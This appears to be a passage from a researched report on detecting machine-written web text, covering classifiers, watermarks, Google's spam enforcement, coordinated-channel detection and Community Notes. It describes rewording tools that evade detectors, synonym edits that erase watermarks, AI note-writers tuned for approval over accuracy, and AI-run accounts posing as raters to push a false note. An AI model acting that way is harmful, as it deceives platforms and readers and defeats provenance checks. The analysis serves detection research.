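Seven sites per model is a small sample, but a detector that misses every site from five different models has clearly stopped working on them. The median Binoculars score for pages on the Wix sites rose from 0.86 to 0.97, a score typical of human writing. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is using two fairly small models from 2023, and the newest models' wording may be about as hard for those two to predict as a person's. The best open alternative, which has a language model rewrite each text, did better but still missed 43 per cent of the new Wix sites.

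With Pangram in place of Binoculars, DeGenTWeb identified all the new Wix sites. Pangram also labelled all 1,320 pages in a sample correctly, while Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5 per cent of them at any single threshold. Half of the sample came from the new Wix sites and half from human-written pages archived in 2014, so the test covered only one new generator and no recent human writing. Zero errors on 660 human-written pages is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.45 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of pages were machine-written, about one in 13 flagged pages would be human-written. In the audit of answer engines described earlier, Pangram missed 31 per cent of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

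Pangram is also expensive. Labelling 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, according to estimates by He and Govindan. They paid roughly $100 for the 1,320 pages, and at that rate a billion pages would cost about $75 million. A large search engine could train its own classifier for less, but would have to keep retraining it.

### Structure instead of wording

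Detectors that depend on wording are vulnerable to rewording, so *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested whether a text's organisation can show that a machine wrote it. The human texts were 2,250 blog posts from 268 companies, all archived before ChatGPT's release. For each post, five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a new one from a brief based on the original.

Another language model then answered 176 multiple-choice questions about each post's structure, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section. A conventional classifier learned which combinations of answers indicate machine writing. The machine-written posts more often outlined their structure in advance, contrasted a modern method with an outdated one, and ended by restating the thesis. Human-written posts referred more to specific dates and periods.

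The structural classifier reached a macro-F1 of 97.0 on posts from companies it hadn't seen in training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recognising human-written and machine-written posts. Detectors based on wording did better on the same unedited posts, and two of them scored 100. The structural classifier still scored 96.1 after each language model had reworded its own posts.

The score looks less impressive as a basis for filtering. The classifier got 29 of the 1,740 unedited test posts wrong, and only 9 of those were machine-written, so it must have flagged 20 of the 290 human-written posts, a false positive rate of 6.9 per cent. If 5 per cent of posts were machine-written, more than half of the posts it flagged would be human-written. A stricter threshold should remove most of these errors, because the classifier ranked nearly all the machine-written posts above the human-written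 ones.

The rewording may also have been a fairly weak test of detection. The models edited their posts passage by passage and had to keep every claim. Although 73 per cent of the 13-word sequences changed, the score of a classifier that used only features of writing style fell by one point, from 88.1 to 87.1. Someone trying to avoid structural detection would presumably change the structure as well, which Madler didn't test.

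The models also wrote each machine-written post in a single pass, and no person revised it. The human authors knew their companies, while the models had only a brief, which could explain some of the difference in structure. Madler runs Sitefire, which sells a generative engine optimisation product, and the two people who checked the language model's answers were affiliated with the company. The code and questions are public, so others can repeat the work.

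### Short, mixed and reworded texts

Most tests use texts of several hundred words with a single author, but shorter texts contain less evidence. In one test that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4 per cent of machine-written texts with 256 tokens and 20 per cent of those with 128. They also cite research in which detectors wrongly flagged many human-written social media posts. DeGenTWeb avoids this problem by discarding short pages, but only 40 per cent of the pages it fetched from sites in Bing's results passed this and its other filters. A search engine that used the same filters would leave most pages unclassified.

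A test based on perplexity alone could also mistake second-language writers' work for a machine's, because learners often rely on common words and set phrases, which are predictable. Binoculars should be less prone to this error because it compares a text's perplexity with an expected level, which is also lower for plain writing. Many second-language writers also use language models to translate or correct their own work. Even an accurate detector will then find machine-written wording in a text whose ideas are the writer's own.

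Studies differ in how they label pages written with both human and AI input. DeGenTWeb counts human writing polished by AI as human, and rarely mislabelled it in tests, whereas Pew's estimate includes pages that AI only edited. By Ahrefs' count, most new pages are mixed, so a filter's operator would have to decide how much machine writing is too much before checking whether a detector can measure it.

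Rewording tools, often sold as "humanizers", alter machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Madler cites a 2023 study in which paraphrasing cut the detection rate of an early likelihood test from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. In another study from that year, trained classifiers' accuracy on paraphrased text was as low as 26 per cent. These results show that rewording can work, but they predate the detectors now on sale and don't measure how well it works today.

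Human reviewers can't reliably correct these mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. The review treats the number of readers as the sample size, which makes it difficult for small studies to meet this standard. Even the results of two raters who recognised machine-written application statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy don't count as clearly above chance. But most of the larger studies found accuracy near 50 per cent. In one of them, university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of machine-written excerpts from German academic writing and 64 per cent of human-written ones. Detectors vary widely, and the software tested in that study was also only slightly better than chance.

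### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's provider adds while the model is writing. The detector then looks for that pattern instead of guessing from the style. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a well-known version in 2023. A simple form of it works like this:

1. Before each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
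2. The software makes the green words slightly more probable, and the model picks a word as usual.
3. A detector with the same key reconstructs the divisions and counts the green words.

About half of the words in a human-written text will be green by chance. For a text of n words with G green ones, the detector computes

z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2, and fewer than one human-written text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. If 26 of 40 words are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.9. About one human-written text in 25 would score at least that high, so a single tweet is usually too short to judge.

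Anthropic announced a different method, a watermark, for its Claude models in August 2026. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark computes this number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether the words in a text match the choices the key would have produced. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into its Gemini models.

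OpenAI followed in October with textGrain. Its first author gives a simplified example in an interview by 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but anyone who knows the key can detect the shift.

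The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that a watermark will sometimes make a model choose a less precise word. That could happen with the green-word method, which favours some words over others, but it is less of a concern for methods that keep the average probabilities unchanged. Anthropic cites a test on live Gemini traffic in which users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers didn't differ significantly, although such ratings would be unlikely to reveal an occasional poor word choice.

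These companies are responding to the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to make generated text identifiable by machines. The accompanying code of practice calls for marking texts longer than 200 tokens. With a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, textGrain's detector found the watermark in roughly 80 per cent of psychology passages of about that length and 95 per cent of those with 400 tokens (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was much worse for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

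Changing words quickly weakens the signal. The table gives OpenAI's results for 400-token passages with some words replaced by synonyms. The middle column is calculated on the assumption that each word's pattern depends on the four words before it.

| Words replaced | Five-word sequences left intact | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 59% | 66% |
| 25% | 24% | 17% |

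If the assumption is roughly right, one new word spoils the check for itself and the next four words. That would explain why detection collapses even when three-quarters of the words still come from the model.

A search engine that relied on watermarks would also miss some machine-written text. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, but OpenAI adds its own by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, though business customers elsewhere can switch it on. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Each company has its own key, so the search engine would need a detector from each one. If it used five, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and unrelated errors, together they would wrongly flag nearly 5 per cent of human-written texts.

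Access to the detectors is also limited. OpenAI accepts applications for access only from researchers and expert organisations, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says Claude's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's watermark in late November.

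Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 pages are machine-written and 60 of those carry a detectable watermark. A page without one still has about a 15 per cent chance of being machine-written, compared with 20 per cent before the check. But a detected watermark doesn't prove that a model came up with the content. Claude generates every word of a translation, so the translation carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original. This could count against people who don't write in English, and BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* lists effects on them among the concerns about an earlier OpenAI watermark. If Claude only lightly proofreads a text, the result may contain too few of its words for the watermark to register.

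### Authorship, quality and truth

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor measure of credibility. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 articles used earlier to test a fake-news detector, treating every machine-written article as false would remove 50 true articles and still pass 100 of the 150 false ones. It would classify 85 per cent of the articles correctly, the same share as labelling them all true.

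Authorship is no better as a measure of quality, since NAVER's blended pages are fairly accurate and content farms publish poor pages written by people. Ramos argues that polished writing should not count as evidence of an applicant's merit, since people with money could buy editing long before language models existed. Polished machine writing should not count against a page either, because the page may contain sound information that its owner could not have expressed as well.

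Authorship matters to the truth of a kettle review when the reviewer is invented, and a detector can help expose such a review. But it would also flag a review by someone who used the kettle and gave a model notes to write up. Telling the two apart would take evidence from outside the text, such as a record that the reviewer bought the kettle.

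## Scoring sites, accounts and networks as well as text

A shop's sales record is useful evidence about a kettle review because a language model can't change it by writing better. Search engines and platforms can also use plenty of other evidence from outside the text, such as the rest of a site, an account's past behaviour, and signs that one person controls many accounts. None of this evidence shows directly whether a page is true, and some of it can be bought.

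### Google's test of purpose and value

Google's search rules once prohibited automatically generated text. Rijo recounts in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026) that Google limited the rule in April 2022 to text meant to manipulate rankings, and said in February 2023 that appropriate use of AI was acceptable. The rule still required Google to recognise automation, but Google conceded in *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that this isn't always possible.

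Google's policy on scaled content abuse, announced in March 2024, applies whether people, software or both produce the pages. Google defines the abuse as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not ...". Its examples include using AI to generate many pages that add no value, republishing other sites' text after translating it or swapping in synonyms, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. Google has never published a page count that triggers the policy, so a site with 10,000 useful machine-written pages could comply.

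Google has to infer a site's purpose from its pages. According to Rijo, Google tells its human raters to look at several pages on a site and give the lowest rating if the site consists of mass-produced pages without value, even if the raters can't tell how the owner produced them. Google uses these ratings to evaluate its ranking systems, and they don't directly change a site's position in search results.

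Value can be hard to judge too. One of Google's examples is combining text from different pages without adding value. In the NAVER experiment, a language model combined pages in almost exactly this way, and the blended pages were correct more often than the originals. Searchers might count that as added value, but the original writers would probably disagree.

Google's guidance on AI content is fairly permissive. It recommends AI for researching a topic and structuring original work. It asks site owners to check machine-written text for accuracy, including the titles and descriptions shown in search results, and to consider telling readers how they used automation. The owner of the household site could use a model to draft the kettle page, then correct and publish it. Publishing 500 near-identical versions for different towns would risk a penalty, even if every sentence were true.

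Google expected its March 2024 ranking changes and earlier work to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40 per cent, and later reported a reduction of 45 per cent. It didn't explain how it measured the reduction. The figure also includes changes to the main ranking systems going back to 2022, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new policy alone.

Sites that mass-produced text could already fall in Google's results under the old rule. In November 2023 a marketer boasted of an "SEO heist", in which the startup Causal had used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics as a rival's spreadsheet tutorials. Rijo cites figures showing that Causal's traffic dropped from roughly 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 in mid-December, almost three months before the new policy.

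### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Google's machine-learning system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without notifying their owners. Google's staff can also impose a manual action, which comes with a notice and a right to appeal. A penalty can also affect a site's income, because Google doesn't allow its ads on pages that break the spam policies. Since December 2024 it has also rejected ads that lead to pages removed from search by a manual action. In the formula for a page's expected return, a penalty can therefore lower both the chance of ranking and the value of a visit.

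Google occasionally improves SpamBrain and announces the change as a spam update. The update that began in August 2025 took nearly 27 days, and Google wouldn't tell Search Engine Roundtable (2025) what share of searches it affected. Google released three more in 2026, in March, June and August. The August update ran from 18 to 21 August and covered all countries and languages, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) reports that Google published no new policy with it, and Google named no target in the official notice.

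Search marketers have tried to work out the target from the sites that fell. GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four of them without naming them:

| Site | What GSQi found | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subject, many countries | Pages built from templates, with AI-generated text in between | Rankings for over 200,000 searches |
| Amazon affiliate | Products copied from Amazon, with AI-generated text underneath | Rankings for over 14,000 searches |
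| Product information | 1.5 million pages, about 85% from templates, and some genuine user contributions | Lower rankings across the whole site |
| High-risk niche | 250,000 pages, with links that redirect visitors to riskier sites | Lost or lower rankings for nearly 25,000 searches |

These cases are consistent with a crackdown on mass production, but GSQi picked them because they had fallen. Similar sites may have kept their positions. GSQi mentions AI-generated text on only two of the four, and both had other problems that could explain the drop.

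Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google’s Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* quotes a marketer who reported that sites automated from the start had fallen, while some that people had first run by hand survived after switching to language models. The marketer acknowledged that the sample was small. The older sites' reputations may have protected them, or their pages may have been better. Other site owners said that their AI-generated pages had risen.

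For a fairer test, researchers could label a random sample of sites with a tool such as DeGenTWeb before an update, then compare changes in rank among sites of similar age and with similar links. Without such a test, nobody outside Google can say how much of the August update concerned machine-written text.

### Google's system for coordinated video channels

Google has been more open about video. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe a system that judges groups of channels instead of single uploads. A spammer can use AI to make every video slightly different, which defeats software that looks for copies. The spammer's channels may still share a script, a template or the same equipment. The system has four main steps:

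1. Find related accounts. A classifier looks for signs that one person or program controls several channels, such as similar timing or similar use of programming interfaces. Google keeps the exact signals secret, but the paper mentions shared internet addresses and devices among those in earlier systems.
2. Find templates. A second classifier looks for repeated storylines, recurring terms in titles and descriptions, and an inhumanly fast pace of uploads. It condenses the pictures, sound and transcripts into a short written summary.
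3. Combine the evidence. A group becomes a candidate for removal if its channels seem to be related and also carry similar synthetic content.
4. Decide. A language model reads the summaries and scores each channel. High scores trigger automatic enforcement, clearly harmless channels pass, and people review the rest.

The language model can be a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google fine-tunes only a small add-on to the model, so engineers can retrain the add-on quickly when spammers adopt a new video generator.

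Google's research site lists two other versions of the paper under the same title, with different figures. In one, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months on a major video platform, an average of 2.6 channels per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, most had only two or three. Many honest creators run two or three channels, which lends some support to Outlook Respawn's (2026) concern about legitimate owners of several channels.

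Mathur and colleagues report error rates for the content classifier. Precision is the share of automatic decisions that are right, and recall is the share of relevant cases that the classifier catches.

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| AI-generated sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
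| AI-generated sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approval | 72% | 95% |

Automatic approvals of shock and gore were the least precise, and 28 per cent of them were wrong. Google set the thresholds for violations high to protect legitimate creators, so the classifier misses about a third of the sexual content.

A 5 per cent error rate would mean that 6,500 of the 130,000 removals were wrong. The true number should be lower, because a channel must also belong to a suspicious cluster to be removed. Mathur and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of decisions were overturned, which would mean fewer than 1,300 channels. But they don't explain who reviewed the decisions, and a wrong removal that nobody contests might never be overturned.

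In the third version, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) tested the system on 16,250 candidate channels a week and found a false positive rate below 0.05 per cent. Given the precision and recall for violations in synthetic-voice stories, a rate this low is possible only if at most about 1 per cent of the channels checked were spam. That seems too few for channels already under suspicion, so the two sets of figures probably describe different stages of the system.

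*The Synthetic Gap*, a companion paper by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, acknowledges that coordination signals often miss related accounts. It proposes AI agents that would investigate suspicious clusters as a human analyst does, for instance by noticing that every channel in a cluster uploads within the same five seconds. The paper reports no accuracy figures, and spammers could learn to stagger their uploads.

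Google developed this system for video, and its error rates may not carry over to articles. A video platform can see how each account uploads, while a search engine mostly sees the finished website. The search engine can still check hosting, publication times and the shared advertising IDs that connect some machine-written sites. But honest sites often share hosting companies and page designs too, so a shared template is weaker evidence on the web.

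### Reputation and its costs

A new page has no clicks and few links, so a search engine has to make a first guess about its quality. Google generally presumes that it matches the other pages on its domain. The formula Google uses is secret, but a simple one shows the consequences:

estimate = (k × starting estimate + n × average quality observed) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of observations of the new pages, such as visits that ended well or badly, and k is the weight of the starting estimate. As an invented example, suppose k is 20 and quality runs from 0 to 100. An honest new site starts with an estimate of 40 and publishes pages worth 80. An old site starts with an estimate of 80, but its new pages are worth 20.

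| Observations of each site's new pages | Honest new site | Old site with poor new pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 | 35 |
| 180 | 76 | 26 |

The new site overtakes the old one after 14 observations. But a search engine learns mostly from the pages it shows, and a site that starts on the fifth page of results may take a long time to get 14 visitors. Lowering k helps new sites, but it also makes it easier to earn a good reputation with a few accurate rewrites and then exploit it.

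Buying an expired web address can avoid the wait for a new site to build a reputation. Since March 2024, Google has treated this as spam if the new owner fills the site with low-value pages mainly to rank well. One of its examples is casino content on a site that used to belong to an elementary school. Google allows an old address to be used for a new, original site, so it again has to judge purpose and value. A change of subject can help identify a takeover, but a buyer who keeps the old subject is harder to spot.

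A company can also pay to publish its content on a site with a better reputation than its own. For example, an educational site might host a company's payday-loan reviews so that they rank higher than they would on the company's own site. Google looks for this by checking whether the hosted section matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who is responsible for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

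Since 30 August 2026, a manual action against a rented section of a site has affected search results only outside the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Inside the area, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that it gradually comes to rank on its own merits. Separation is gentler than a manual action because it removes the advantage the section gets from its host without adding a penalty, but the section may keep some of that advantage in the meantime.

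Google allows paid links if the site carrying them labels them so that they don't count towards ranking. It treats unlabelled paid links as spam when their purpose is to raise rankings. When its systems cancel the effect of spam links, the site they point to loses any ranking benefit it had gained and can't recover it by cleaning up. This reduces the reward for buying links, provided that Google can identify the paid ones.

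A site can also keep a bad reputation after it stops the behaviour that caused it. *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's John Mueller warned that the company's systems may still assess a site by its old mass-produced pages. Google says that improvement after a spam update may take months. If past spam counted against a site only briefly, spammers could clean up for a short time and start again, but counting it for longer also hurts an honest buyer who takes over a neglected site.

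Favouring well-linked publishers has some justification, since Visokay and colleagues found that fewer of these publishers' pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. But nearly three-quarters of the pages in the survey's least-linked tier contained none, so a search engine that marked down the whole tier to avoid machine writing would mostly be marking down human authors.

Evidence from other websites could help newcomers, but often there isn't any. Salcedo and Edu (2026), in *Reddit Community Signals as a Supplementary Domain-Reputation Feature in Spam Classification*, tested whether Reddit discussions of a sender's domain help to identify spam in 5,582 emails from the early 2000s. The best classifier's accuracy rose by 0.55 percentage points to 97.94 per cent, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The discussions seemed most informative for rare domains, but about 70 per cent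 of the emails had no Reddit signal. The discussions were also more recent than the emails, so the test doesn't show that they would have been available in time to warn anyone.

### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, applies reputation to the people who judge content. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. In its basic published form, the method predicts each rating as

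rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is a baseline for all ratings. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. X doesn't ask about politics. Its software estimates all these values from who rated which notes and how, so "viewpoint" is whatever division best explains the disagreements. The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after the shared viewpoint has explained what it can. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if its helpfulness reaches about 0.4.

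Suppose that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1 (invented values). Ninety people in the first camp rate note A helpful, and ten in the second rate it unhelpful. In each camp, 70 per cent rate note B helpful.

| Note | Average rating | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.50 | No |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

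For note A, the first camp's rating is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1, and the second camp's is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The real method also pulls its estimates towards zero, and pulls helpfulness harder than viewpoint, so a note with only a few partisan ratings gets a low helpfulness score. X has since added more models and conditions.

Requiring agreement from both camps makes a note's score hard to raise by recruiting allies, but both camps can share a mistake. If one camp rejects an accurate correction, the note may never appear, and most proposed notes are never shown.

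In July 2025 X began letting outside developers' AI programs propose notes, while leaving the ratings to people. A program can check far more posts than volunteers can, and the scoring method works regardless of who wrote a note, so the raters' time becomes the limit. If they supply 10,000 ratings a day (an assumed number), 500 proposed notes can get 20 ratings each, but 5,000 can get only two each, too few to judge any of them. X would have to limit the programs or decide which notes raters see first.

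Programs that learn from past ratings may also get better at writing notes that both camps approve of than notes that are accurate, for instance by using a calm, neutral tone and plausible sources. A bigger danger is AI-run accounts that pose as raters. An attacker could have some accounts vote with each camp for months, then have them all support the same false note. The method would count this as agreement across viewpoints. Stopping this attack would require the kind of account grouping that Google uses for video.

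### Signed records of origin

A signed record lets a publisher vouch for a file. The publisher's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity maintains C2PA, the main standard for such records. A C2PA record can also list the tools and edits used to make an image or video.

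A watermark in the wording usually survives copying and pasting, whereas a signed record stays with the original file unless the software copies it too. But signed records also work for human writing, and honest authors have a reason to keep them. Spammers have no such reason, and Mathur and colleagues point out that they can strip out the record or use open models that never add one, so a missing record proves little until nearly every honest publisher signs their work.

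Unsigned declarations are simpler but rely on honesty. Google requires online shops in its Merchant Center to mark AI-generated images in the file's metadata and to label AI-generated product titles and descriptions, but a dishonest seller can leave these out.

For the kettle review, a shop could sign a statement that a particular account had bought the kettle. A search engine could then give the review some credit even if a language model had written it from the buyer's notes. The signature wouldn't show that the buyer had used the kettle or was telling the truth. A company could still buy its own kettles to plant praise, though each fake review would cost it the fees and postage on a sale. An honest reviewer who had received the kettle as a present would have no signed proof of purchase.
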